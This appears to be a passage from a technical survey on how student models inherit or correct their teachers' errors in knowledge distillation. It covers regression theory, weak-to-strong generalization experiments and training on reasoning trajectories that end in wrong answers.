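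*Skill generalization* means combining facts that no single source had together, for example to name the capital of a person's birth country when one expert wrote about the person and another about the country. A one-billion-parameter Llama model answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts such as guessing the most common answer of the right type. Writing out the intermediate step raised the model's accuracy to over 60%.

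A dataset generated by a single teacher leaves much less room for skill selection. If the teacher writes as confidently and as often about its weak subjects as about its strong ones, nothing in the text favours the right answer. The student's representation can sometimes filter out a teacher's error, but that depends on the student, not on how varied the data are.

### Bias and noise in regression

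The difference between kinds A and B has an exact counterpart in linear regression, where the answers are numbers. Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, study a teacher with coefficients $\theta_T$ that adds random noise of variance $\sigma_T^2$ to each answer. The true coefficients are $\theta^*$. A student fits the teacher's answers on training inputs $X$ by least squares, and its expected squared error on $n$ test inputs is

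$$\frac{1}{n}\big\|X_{\text{test}}(\theta_T-\theta^*)\big\|^2 \;+\; \frac{\sigma_T^2}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\big(X_{\text{test}}(X^\top X)^{-1}X_{\text{test}}^\top\big) \;+\; \sigma_\eta^2$$

The first term is the teacher's bias, the distance between its average answer and the truth. The second comes from the teacher's noise. The last is random variation in the test answers, which no model can predict.

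If training and test inputs are alike, the noise term is roughly $\sigma_T^2 d/N$ for noise variance $\sigma_T^2$, $d$ features and $N$ training examples. With ten features and a noise variance of 4, the noise adds about 0.4 to the error at 100 examples and 0.004 at 10,000. A bias term of 1 adds 1 to the error in both cases.

Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *Residual-as-Teacher*, prove something similar for more flexible models. Their teacher fits a curve to labelled data with a fixed penalty that makes the curve too smooth. The student learns to match the teacher's predictions and can use any penalty. They construct problems in which the student's worst-case error stays above a positive constant however much labelled data the teacher receives, although another way of using the same teacher brings the error towards zero. The student learns the peaks as the teacher has flattened them, and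 more examples only make it copy them more precisely. The theorem doesn't show that every biased teacher causes this problem, but in their simulations with small neural networks, the student's error also levelled off above zero.

### Differences between students of one teacher

If two developers each collect a fresh set of answers from the same unstable teacher and train identical students on them, the trained students will differ because the teacher's random mistakes differ between the two sets. In linear regression, Cui and Pei prove that the variance between such students is proportional to $\sigma_T^2$.

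They checked this on a data set of Boston house prices, training 1,000 students at each noise level. The variance between linear students grew about in proportion to the teacher's noise, as predicted. The variance between neural networks grew faster than that. Individual students also became less accurate in both cases.

Students of the same teacher all learn the same bias, so the bias term doesn't contribute to the differences between them. They can therefore agree closely and all be wrong, which makes their agreement weak evidence that an answer is correct.

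Language models behaved differently in a test by Cui and Pei, who trained ten DistilGPT2 students on GPT-2's answers to biomedical questions, starting all ten from the same parameters. Raising the teacher's temperature hardly changed how much the students differed from one another, but small random changes to the starting parameters made them differ considerably. An unstable teacher was therefore not the main source of variation between students in this test.

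### Storing one response or several

A student that memorises one stored response per question is wrong on 40% of questions of kind A, as the table above shows. Lowering its temperature won't help, because it was trained on only one of the teacher's possible responses to each question.

Training on a single response can also make a student more certain than its teacher. In tests with GPT-2, Cui and Pei found that students' answers varied noticeably less than the teacher's, and attribute this to training on a single sample. Their evidence is mixed, because in another test, which trained 20 students on identical teacher outputs, the students' answers varied slightly more than the teacher's.

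Averaging $k$ teacher responses to the same input reduces the variance from $\sigma_T^2$ to $\sigma_T^2/k$ if the teacher's errors are independent. Cui and Pei prove that, for linear regression, the variance of the student's coefficients and the variance between students also fall in proportion to $1/k$. Averaging five responses therefore removes 80% of this variance but does not change the bias.

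The gains were smaller for language models. The researchers converted the students' answers and the reference answers into vectors and measured their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Training on one response per prompt gave a similarity of 0.319, training on three separate responses gave 0.346, and training on five gave 0.353. The best method with five responses reached 0.365. The noise that distillation added, compared with training directly on the reference answers, fell by about a fifth, from 0.173 to 0.136. The variance between students rose slightly, from 0.015 to 0.017.

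These models are old and very small, so the numbers may not carry over to current ones. Cosine similarity is also a crude measure of correctness, because an answer that names the drug target KRAS G12D instead of G12C would probably score almost the same as the right one.

Cui and Pei also propose combining the teacher's average answer with the student's own, weighting each by the inverse of its variance. This minimizes the target's variance but doesn't account for bias. A teacher that wrongly answers "Sydney" every time has no variance, so it would receive all the weight.

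### Rare classes

The evidence so far is theoretical or comes from small tests. In *Teacher's pet*, Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) made an early attempt to measure error inheritance directly in image classification. They tested whether distillation helps all classes equally by comparing distilled students to identical networks trained only on the true labels.

On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, training a 34-layer network on the output of another with the same design raised average accuracy by 0.4 percentage points but lowered accuracy on the ten worst classes by 2.6 points. Across six teacher-student pairs, accuracy on the ten worst classes fell by 0.4 to 3.8 points.

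Lukasik and colleagues studied a version of the CIFAR-100 image dataset in which they had made some classes rare. They sorted the 100 classes into ten groups by the teacher's accuracy. In five groups, the teacher on average gave some wrong class a higher probability than the right one. The student was generally even less accurate than the teacher in those groups, which the researchers describe as the student amplifying errors.

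*On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (2023) offers a possible reason. It proves that, in a linear model, distillation exaggerates the tendency of gradient descent, the usual training method, to learn the dominant patterns in the data first. If the same happens in the networks that Lukasik and colleagues used, it would hurt rare classes most, but the proof does not cover those networks.

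Distillation does not always cause this harm. On the standard versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy on the worst class as well as on average. It did the same on a version of CIFAR-10 with rare classes, so rarity alone does not predict the harm. The harm seems to require a teacher that is confidently wrong about a class. The ImageNet results are also based on few images. Ten classes have only 500 validation images in total, so a drop of 2.6 points is 13 images, and the worst ten classes may differ between the two students.

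Distillation can also lower accuracy for some groups of people while raising it overall. On a data set for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, distillation between random forests (models made of many decision trees) raised overall accuracy by 3.1 points but lowered it by 5.9 points for Asian men and 2.4 points for Black women.

### Do students copy errors more readily than right answers?

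Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026) ran a much larger test in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, training over 4,000 models in 22 setups that covered images, audio and text. In most setups, the student had the same architecture and starting parameters as the teacher. It learned from a mixture of the true labels and the teacher's probabilities, with the teacher's share $\alpha$ set to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9.

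Two networks trained on the same data agree on many answers even without distillation, so the researchers used two controls. One trained on the true labels alone, with the data in a different order from the teacher's. The other used the distillation loss but replaced the teacher's probabilities with equal probabilities for every class, which contain no information. The researchers then measured how much distillation raised agreement with the teacher beyond the better control, separately for inputs the teacher got right and inputs it got wrong. If agreement rose more on the inputs it got wrong, they called this negative asymmetric transfer, where "negative" means incorrect, not harmful.

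The effect was largest in a small language model that predicts Shakespeare's text character by character. The student's agreement with its teacher rose by up to 10 percentage points on the teacher's wrong predictions and by just over 2 on its right ones. When the student was half as wide as its teacher, agreement rose by 6.3 points on wrong predictions and 1.9 on right ones. As the student's width grew from 10% to 100% of the teacher's, agreement increased more than fivefold on wrong predictions and about 2.4-fold on right ones.

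Results on images were less consistent. On TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, teachers that fitted their training data almost perfectly passed on almost none of their errors. Training the teachers on randomly altered images made them more accurate on new images but made them fit the training data less closely, and students' agreement with their errors rose by about 12 points. A teacher that reproduces the training labels almost perfectly adds little information to them, so the student can learn few errors from it.

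The researchers explain the effect by looking at the gradient. For a wrong class $k$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the student's raw score is

$$p_k^{(s)} - \alpha\, p_k^{(t)}$$

where $p_k^{(s)}$ and $p_k^{(t)}$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities. Training stops pushing when the student's probability equals $\alpha$ times the teacher's. If the teacher gives a wrong answer 0.8, the student's target is 0.72 at $\alpha = 0.9$ and only 0.08 at $\alpha = 0.1$.

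They also planted an error by training a teacher on text with every "the" changed to "tha". The students' labels still came from the unaltered text. On test prompts containing "th", the teacher wrote "tha" 454 times and "the" 285 times, while students trained without the teacher averaged 106 "tha" and 665 "the". When the teacher's share of the loss was 0.9, students wrote "tha" 436 times and "the" 344 times. At 0.5 the counts were 199 and 583, and at 0.1 the error had no visible effect. So a student can copy a specific mistake from its teacher even when its own labels contradict it, but only if the teacher's share of the loss is large enough.

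Some of the asymmetry could arise without any special tendency to copy mistakes. Controls already agree with the teacher on most of its correct predictions, because both have learned the correct answers. If that agreement is 95%, it can rise by at most 5 points, while 50% agreement on the teacher's errors could rise by up to 50. The gradient is also no reason to expect a special tendency to copy mistakes, since it pulls the student towards the teacher's probabilities whether they are right or wrong.

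Copying an error also doesn't lower a student's accuracy if the student would otherwise have made a different one. In the Shakespeare experiment, students trained with a teacher share of 0.9 shared many more of the teacher's mistakes than students trained on the true text alone, yet they were slightly more accurate, predicting 58.1% of characters correctly against 57.4%. In most of the image and audio tests, however, the control with equal probabilities was the most accurate, so much of the benefit there may come from less confident targets rather than from information in the teacher's predictions.

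*How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) compares the mistakes that distillation adds with those it removes. In this particle physics task, a classifier identifies what produced a jet, which is a spray of particles. The students inherited some of their teachers' mistakes, but distillation removed many more mistakes than it added. The exception was a group of jets on which a student trained without a teacher did better than the teacher. On those jets, distillation pulled students towards the teacher's errors.

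## Can a student become better than a faulty teacher?

A student trained only on its teacher's labels can become more accurate than the teacher. When the student is the stronger model, researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization. Low-temperature sampling improves accuracy only where the teacher's most frequent answer is right, but a stronger student can also correct some mistakes that its teacher makes every time.

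### The 2023 experiment

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) wanted to know whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, they had small models supervise large ones as a stand-in. All the models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest.

They first fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a large model on those labels. Finally, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find its ceiling, the score it could reach with a perfect teacher. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

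$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered half the gap, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. The research group EleutherAI points out that a student imitating its teacher perfectly, flaws included, has a PGR of 0.

The students beat their teachers in almost every setting, but the margins varied widely. On 22 language tasks with two possible answers, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was roughly as capable as GPT-2. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest teachers, but sometimes more than 40% when teacher and student were close in size. When predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

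The students also learned some of their teachers' mistakes. A student's agreement with its teacher was often noticeably higher than the teacher's accuracy, which would be impossible if the student never repeated a mistake. In the preference task, when the student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen every example once. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best moment would have raised the recovered share by 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires correct labels. Burns and colleagues expect that, with unlimited data, plain training on the teacher's labels would end in perfect imitation, as the earlier argument about the loss implies.

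Larger students repeated fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to copy them. To see whether the kind of error mattered, the researchers ran a simpler test with linear classifiers on science questions. The teachers used only some of the student's features, so the student could reproduce their answers exactly, and it ended up hardly more accurate than they were. When the researchers instead trained the student on equally accurate labels with random errors, it became much more accurate than the labels. When they added random errors to one of the original teachers' labels, the student removed those errors but kept the systematic ones, returning to about that teacher's accuracy.

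By 2025, other researchers had tested the effect on images as well as text, and much of the work had shifted to explaining when it occurs. The effect is less dependable when the student has to write out its reasoning. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) report in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* that GPT-3.5-Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from weaker models' solutions to GSM8K problems. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses on-policy training, and *Trust Functions* (2026) studies learning when to trust the weak teacher.

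### Which part of the error the student inherits

Suppose a student estimates house prices from floor area alone. If its teacher overprices large houses, the student learns to do the same. If the teacher instead adds $20,000 to the price of every house with an even street number and subtracts $20,000 from the rest, the student cannot reproduce the pattern, because street numbers have nothing to do with floor area. With enough examples, the additions and subtractions cancel out, even though the teacher makes these errors consistently.

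Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, state this exactly for numerical answers and squared loss. Let $f$ be the true function and $g = f + e$ the teacher's, so that $e$ is the teacher's error. The student can represent only certain functions, such as all weighted sums of a fixed set of features. Given unlimited teacher labels, it learns the function in that set closest to $g$, called the projection $Pg$. Write $Q$ for the operation that keeps what the projection leaves out, so that $e = Pe + Qe$. The student's error is then

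$$Pg - f = Pe - Qf$$

The two parts on the right are perpendicular, so their average squares add up, as in Pythagoras's theorem. Writing $\|\cdot\|^2$ for the average square of a function over the inputs gives

$$\text{teacher: } \|e\|^2 = \|Pe\|^2 + \|Qe\|^2, \qquad \text{student: } \|Pg - f\|^2 = \|Pe\|^2 + \|Qf\|^2$$

The student inherits all of $\|Pe\|^2$, the part of the teacher's error that it can represent, and filters out $\|Qe\|^2$, the part it cannot. It also has an error of $\|Qf\|^2$ from its own limits, which it would have even with perfect labels. In the example, this error comes from ignoring everything about a house except its floor area. The student has a lower error than its teacher exactly when $\|Qe\|^2$ is larger than $\|Qf\|^2$.

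Li and Cai give an example in which the teacher's average squared error is 5 in both of two cases, and the student's own limits cost it 2:

| | Error the student can represent | Error it cannot represent | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Second case | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 + 2 = 6 |

The student does better than its teacher in the first case and worse in the second, so a developer cannot tell from the teacher's accuracy alone whether training on its labels will help.

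A stronger model can benefit from being unable to represent some functions. A student that could represent every function would have $Qe = 0$ and, with unlimited data, would copy its teacher completely. In this picture, a strong student is one whose features represent the truth well and the teacher's mistakes badly. If they represent the truth perfectly, then $\|Qf\|^2 = 0$ and the student's improvement over the teacher equals its average squared distance from the teacher's labels.

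When the student's features cannot express the truth perfectly, its distance from the teacher's labels no longer shows how much it has improved, so the developer needs some clean labels to measure the improvement. In simulations by Li and Cai, the rank correlation between teachers' accuracy and their value to the student was only 0.34 when the errors were structured, compared with 0.70 when the errors had no preferred direction.

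The split applies only to students that learn an exact projection. Many training methods also shrink the student's outputs towards zero, and a teacher's error can then cancel the student's. For example, if the true value is 1 and the student always learns to output half of its teacher's value, a perfect teacher produces a student that outputs 0.5. If the teacher wrongly outputs 2, the student outputs the correct value of 1.

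Li and Cai's results assume squared loss and a linear learner that treats every teacher's labels the same way, such as one that trains only a final layer on fixed features. Full fine-tuning of a language model changes the features, so the split between inherited and filtered error can shift during training. All their experiments are synthetic. The projection is therefore a useful picture for language models, but it can't predict how much a given student will gain.

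### When the student's data differ from the teacher's

Most photographs of cows show pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a model may learn to recognise the background instead of the animal. This link between animal and background is a spurious correlation, and the photographs with unusual backgrounds form a minority group. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) found that a student is in greater danger of failing when the proportion of minority-group examples in its data differs from that in its teacher's data than when both datasets have the same imbalance.

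They analyse linear regression on fixed features. Both models can express the truth exactly, so the teacher errs only because its labelled data are limited and noisy. The student's features separate the animal from the background more cleanly. The formulas are simplest when the two models represent the background in completely different ways and the student has plenty of teacher-labelled examples. Up to a common factor, the errors are then

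$$\text{teacher: } p + m\,(\eta_{\text{test}} - \eta_T)^2, \qquad \text{student: } 1 + m\,(\eta_S - \eta_T)^2$$

Here $\eta_T$, $\eta_S$ and $\eta_{\text{test}}$ are the minority group's shares of the teacher's training data, the student's training data and the test data. The number $p$ is one more than the number of background features the teacher uses, and $m$ measures how clearly the groups differ.

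If $p = 3$, $m = 50$, the teacher's training data have a 40% minority share, and the test has equal groups, the teacher's error is $3 + 50 \times 0.01 = 3.5$. A student whose data also have a 40% minority share has an error of 1. With a 10% share, the student's error is $1 + 50 \times 0.09 = 5.5$, which is worse than the teacher's. More examples with the same imbalance do not help.

The student does worse because it cannot represent the teacher's background features, so it learns the teacher's rule averaged over the student's own mix of photographs. The teacher's rule is most precise on the mix the teacher trained on and becomes less precise the more a mix differs from it.

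Liu and colleagues tested this on four image collections with five pretrained vision models, training only the final layer. When the teacher's data were heavily imbalanced, students gained on average if their own data had the same imbalance, and the gain shrank as their data became more balanced. Balancing the student's data helped when the teacher had trained on balanced data. A developer who corrects the imbalance only in the student's data could therefore make the result worse.

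The same researchers propose a second round of training on the examples the student is most confident about, with a loss that penalises the student less for confidently disagreeing with the teacher. This second round raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons where one data set was balanced and the other was not.

### When training goes on too long

A student can also correct its teacher's errors early in training and lose the correction later. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies this with artificial data in which some signals are easy to learn and others are hard. In the paper's illustration, a dog's face is an easy signal and its tail is a hard one. The teacher is a linear network that cannot learn the hard signals, so it labels pictures with a face correctly but does no better than chance when only a tail is visible. The student is a two-layer network that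 can learn both kinds of signal.

The student learns about tails from pictures that show both a face and a tail. The teacher labels these pictures correctly because of the face, and the student can connect the label to the tail as well. With enough such pictures, the student can then recognise dogs from the tail alone, which the teacher cannot do.

Oh and colleagues prove that, if the training set is large, at some point early in training the student predicts the true label of every training example, including those the teacher mislabelled, and makes almost no errors on new examples. They don't prove what happens later, but in their simulations the student's accuracy then fell to about the teacher's level or below. They suggest this happens because the student soon fits the correctly labelled examples so well that they have little further effect on training, and the mislabelled ones dominate.

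The outcome also depends on the amount of data. In simulations with a teacher that was 85.1% accurate, a student trained on 75 examples stayed near the teacher's accuracy, while one trained on 2,000 surpassed it even after fitting all the labels. With 20,000 examples, the student's accuracy was nearly perfect at first and then declined.

The researchers also trained networks on altered images of handwritten digits, with some digits made very faint. The student was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than its teacher with 500 examples, 2.4 points more accurate with 1,000, and only 0.7 points more accurate with 2,500. The student's results varied by 1 to 4 points between runs, and there were only five runs of each size, so this is weak evidence that the student's advantage shrinks between 1,000 and 2,500 examples. Burns and colleagues saw accuracy fall in much larger models, which makes the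 effect more credible, though the cause there may be different.

### When the supervision is biased

Somerstep and colleagues ask whether a student would approach the true answers if it had unlimited data, which is a more demanding standard than beating its teacher. In their setup, a pretrained student already contains several "concepts", such as a desirable and an undesirable persona, but mixes them in the wrong proportions. The developer wants to change only the proportions. The teacher's labels indicate the right proportions, but its answers within each concept are biased, and the student has no information about the bias.

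Under these assumptions, they prove that two common methods never fully recover the true function. Their version of training on weak labels fits the teacher's labels and the student's original data together. Because both sources are biased, mixing them generally leaves an error that more data cannot remove.

The other method, label refinement, prompts the student with some teacher-labelled examples to write new labels, then trains it on them. The student uses the examples to infer which concept the teacher intended, but it usually keeps some probability on the others. If it gives the desired persona a probability of 0.9, about a tenth of the new labels still come from the undesirable one. This error shrinks exponentially when the concepts lead to very different answers, so it can be small.

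In Somerstep and colleagues' model, a third procedure does recover the truth. It separates the concepts in both sets of data, then takes their proportions from the teacher's labels and the answers within each concept from the student. It can match the concepts only if each of the teacher's biased versions is closer to its own counterpart than to any other. They describe the procedure as idealised and possibly impractical for tasks such as mathematics.

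They tried all three on a small persona task with GPT-4o-mini as the student and four weaker models as teachers. Training on the weak labels made the student's answers less accurate. Refinement preserved accuracy but transferred the persona only partly. A version of the third procedure, which grouped the student's own answers and trained the student on the group closest to the teacher's answers, both preserved accuracy and transferred the persona. The task suits that procedure because its two personas are easy to tell apart.

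These proofs are consistent with the gains that Burns and colleagues measured. A student can recover half or even nine tenths of the gap and still have an error that more data will not remove.

### What the student brings to the training

A student seems to overcome a systematic error mainly when it already has knowledge, or a way of representing the problem, that conflicts with the error. Burns and colleagues found evidence of such knowledge by adding a loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when those predictions contradict the teacher's labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The term contains no correct answers, so the improvement must have come from what the student had learned in pretraining. For small students, the term made results slightly worse.

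The researchers also trained linear classifiers on correct labels, using the student's internal features as input. Averaged over a set of language tasks, the classifiers scored 72% with features from the pretrained student, 78% with features from a student fine-tuned on the teacher's faulty labels, and 82% with features from a student fine-tuned entirely on correct labels. Fine-tuning on faulty labels had therefore made the correct answers easier for a linear classifier to predict from the student's features, even though the student's own answers still repeated some of the errors.

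This advantage nearly disappears if the student can easily copy its teacher. When the researchers added the teacher's opinion to every question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?", the average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence term, it fell from around 0.8 to about 0.05. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may be very good at predicting what their human supervisors would say, which would make this imitation easy.

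They also warn that their language results may be too optimistic, because the pretraining text probably contained similar questions with good answers. An experiment with images avoids part of this problem. The teacher was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, and the student used features from a network trained without classification labels. The student reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, so its useful knowledge did not have to come from labelled examples.

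Two papers from May 2026 also focus on what the student learned in earlier training. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* describes the effect as drawing out features from latent knowledge, and *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* examines the role of pretraining. But pretraining isn't always necessary. The student in Oh and colleagues' experiments started from random parameters and could still correct its teacher because its design let it learn the hard signals.

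A student with neither advantage has no basis for rejecting a consistent mistake. If a teacher always gives the wrong target for a new drug, and the student has learned nothing else about that drug or its chemistry, the wrong answer is as easy to learn as the right one. This is likely to happen often when developers use a teacher to move a student into an unfamiliar domain.

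## Does it harm the student if the teacher's reasoning ends in a wrong answer?

Unlike a wrong label, a reasoning trajectory that ends in a wrong answer may contain mistakes in only a few of its thousand tokens, and the training loss is summed over all of them. In several experiments, students trained only on such trajectories improved almost as much as students trained on correct ones. In others, the wrong trajectories did real harm to the students, and the difference seems to depend on what was wrong with the trajectories.

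### Training on wrong trajectories alone

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, took 3,000 problems from a public mathematics collection and had Qwen3-4B answer each one 16 times. A program checked the final answers against the reference answers and marked 22,222 correct and 25,778 incorrect. The researchers then trained one copy of each of four models on the trajectories that ended in correct answers and another copy on those that ended in incorrect answers. On five mathematics tests, the copies trained on incorrect trajectories were 97.7% as accurate as the other copies, and their gain over the untrained models was 94.7% as large.

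On tests of general knowledge, graduate-level science and programming, correct and incorrect trajectories gave the same students average scores within about a point of each other, with neither consistently ahead. The result was similar when the training trajectories answered science questions instead of mathematics problems. In that case, a four-billion-parameter student's score on non-mathematical tests rose from 23.4% to 37.6% with correct trajectories and to 38.5% with incorrect ones. With a different teacher, Gemma 3 12B, mathematics scores were also nearly equal. The gap was wider, 46.5% against 44.4%, when Qwen3-4B wrote much longer trajectories in its "thinking" mode.

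Yu and colleagues also tested whether wrong trajectories can help when correct ones are scarce. A 1.7-billion-parameter student trained on 512 correct trajectories scored 20.4% in mathematics. Adding five incorrect trajectories for every correct one raised this to 26.4%. But the larger set had six times as many trajectories, and the student went through each set 15 times, so it also got about six times as much training. The experiment shows that adding wrong trajectories can help, but it doesn't show that they are as good as more correct ones. The benefit shrank as the number of correct trajectories grew.

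### Less favourable comparisons

Other researchers have found greater harm. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 4,600 long trajectories from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, and compared correct trajectories with an equal number of incorrect ones. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained three students on the reasoning of smaller teachers. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) used several tasks, including Countdown, in which the model must reach a target number by combining three or four given numbers with basic arithmetic.

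The table's last column gives the gain from wrong trajectories as a share of the gain from correct ones. For Yu and colleagues, the table shows the students with the best and worst results under the usual cross-entropy loss.

| Experiment | Untrained | Wrong only | Correct only | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 19.1% | 43.2% | 42.8% | 102% |
| Yu and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 17.5% | 26.7% | 29.2% | 79% |
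| Li and colleagues, Qwen2.5 32B | 56.7% | 63.1% | 66.3% | 67% |
| Yuan and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 30.7% | 43.8% | 50.8% | 65% |
| Yuan and colleagues, Qwen2.5 14B | 35.9% | 50.3% | 53.2% | 83% |
| Yuan and colleagues, Qwen2.5 32B | 38.9% | 55.9% | 59.8% | 81% |
| Chandra and colleagues, Countdown, Llama 3.1 8B | near 0% | 21% | 38% | about 55% |

(For the 14-billion-parameter student, Yuan and colleagues also give 53.53% for correct trajectories in their text, but its five test scores average 53.18%.)

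Some of these gaps rest on very few questions. Three quarters of the gap in the experiment by Li and colleagues comes from three of the 30 problems in the AIME 2024 competition. Most of the gap for the largest student of Yuan and colleagues comes from six of the 40 problems in its test. The Countdown result is more reliable, because the test had about 1,000 problems and the two training sets were the same size. The other two students in that experiment also scored about half as high when trained on wrong trajectories as when trained on correct ones.

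Yuan and colleagues also report a case in which wrong trajectories probably made the student worse. The teacher had half a billion parameters and solved 32% of the problems in MATH500. Its seven-billion-parameter student solved 60% before training, but 52% after training on all of the teacher's trajectories. When the researchers kept only the correct trajectories, the student reached 69%. Filtering therefore made a difference of 17 points with this teacher, compared with 0.2 points on the same test for the 32-billion-parameter student, which had a much better teacher.

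This may help to explain why researchers disagree about filtering. In all three comparisons by Yuan and colleagues, students trained only on correct trajectories did better on average than students trained on an unfiltered set. *Stepwise-Querying* (Yu, Wang and Wang, 2026) reports the opposite but gives no figures. Its teachers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, are far stronger than any in the table, so they probably produced fewer wrong trajectories, with less serious errors. The unfiltered set was also larger.

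### The behavioural hypothesis

Yu and colleagues explain their result with what they call the behavioural hypothesis. On this view, a student trained on long reasoning mainly learns how to split a problem into parts, link each step to the next and sustain a long derivation. It draws the facts from its own pretraining, so a wrong fact in the trajectory does little damage.

The researchers tested students on the training problems themselves to see whether they had memorised the wrong answers. A student that had would score close to zero. The Qwen3-4B student rose from 13.1% to 34.6% after training on wrong trajectories, compared with 36.4% after training on correct ones. But the student trained on correct trajectories had evidently not memorised its answers either, since it had seen solutions to these problems and still scored below the teacher's 46%. Three passes through the data were apparently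 too few to memorise any answers, so the test doesn't show that students can resist wrong answers when they train for longer.

Two more experiments by the same researchers support the hypothesis more directly. In one, they trained students only on problems the students could already solve in at least seven of eight attempts. The students improved about as much as they did when trained on 3,000 random problems, although they could have learned few new answers. In the other, the researchers varied the number of problems but kept the number of trajectories roughly constant. The Qwen3-4B student scored 43.8% whether it trained on 500 problems with 128 attempts each or 16,000 problems with four attempts each, counting attempts before filtering.

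Li and colleagues tested how much the organisation of the reasoning matters by splitting the reasoning in correct trajectories into steps and altering those steps, while leaving the final written solution unchanged. Shuffling all the steps lowered the student's average score from 66.3% to 56.1%, about where it had been before training. Deleting the steps lowered it to 49.5%, and inserting extra steps lowered it to 44.5% in the most severe case. Although the altered trajectories still ended in the right answer, they were much worse for the student than coherent ones with a wrong answer.

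The way a teacher writes can also matter more than its accuracy. Yuan and colleagues compared a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length with a 32-billion-parameter teacher that had not had this training. The small teacher scored 27.5% on a test of competition problems, and the large one scored 42.5%. But the small teacher's student scored higher than the large teacher's on all four tests that the researchers compared. On MATH500, for example, the students scored 71.2% and 67.2%, respectively.

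Chandra and colleagues offer a partly different explanation, that students learn best from text similar to what they would write themselves. On competition mathematics, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B reached at most 17% and 19% when trained on human solutions, but 23% when trained on a larger model's trajectories. Having a model paraphrase the human solutions also improved the results. This can explain why students sometimes learn more from a model's wrong trajectories than from correct human solutions. It is also consistent with students learning almost equally well from a teacher's right and wrong trajectories, since both are written in much the same style.

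### How wrong are the wrong trajectories?

An automatic check of the final answer treats a small slip and complete nonsense alike. Yu and colleagues give an example in which the teacher has to calculate

$$\frac{8}{4}\cdot\frac{12}{8}\cdot\frac{16}{12}\cdots\frac{2008}{2004}$$

Like the correct trajectory, the wrong one rewrites each factor as $(k+1)/k$ and cancels almost everything. But it counts $k$ from 2 to 502 instead of from 1 to 501, so it gets 503/2 instead of 502. Trajectories in this experiment averaged 1,337 tokens. If a mistake like this makes 40 of those tokens wrong, 97% of what the student learns to imitate is still sound. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their set contains many such near misses and that their conclusion applies mainly to local mistakes.

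Other evidence also suggests that wrong trajectories contain useful parts. *Don't Think Longer, Think Wisely* (2025) examined wrong responses from a small reasoning model and estimated how likely the model was to answer correctly if it stopped reasoning at various earlier points. In many cases, the model would probably have been right if it had stopped at one of those points.

Some answers marked wrong may have been correct. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify the errors in 3,660 mathematics trajectories that had failed the automatic check. It put 2,599 (71%) in a category called "Evaluation System" and 195 in logical errors. If "Evaluation System" refers to faults in the grading, as its name suggests, many of these trajectories were fine.

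Yu, Wang and Wang tested whether the quality of the steps matters. They trained four students on correct trajectories for school mathematics and then mixed in others that ended in wrong answers. Accuracy rose by 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points when the added trajectories contained many valid steps, and fell for all four students when they contained few. The added trajectories ended in wrong answers in both cases, so the steps must have made the difference. Chandra and colleagues cite similar findings by Havrilla and Iyer from 2024 that language models tolerated many isolated miscalculations in their training data, but that even a few logical errors that corrupted all the later steps did serious harm.

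A correct final answer doesn't guarantee useful reasoning either. When a teacher fails to solve a problem, developers sometimes show it the right answer and ask for a chain of reasoning that leads there. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared such chains with ones written without seeing the answer, keeping the problems, the model and the correctness filter the same. Training a strong model on chains it had written after seeing the answer sharply lowered its accuracy. These chains argued backwards from the answer and often stated it early. The harm came mainly from telling the model to reach the given answer, not from just showing it the answer. A filter that checks only the final answer passes all these chains, because they all end correctly.

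### Scattered errors and planted ones

Wrong answers may also do little harm when they differ from one another, since scattered errors tend to average out. The overall scores that Yu and colleagues report probably also reflect problems on which the teacher kept giving the same wrong answer, so students trained on correct and incorrect data could score the same overall even if the incorrect data hurt performance on those problems.

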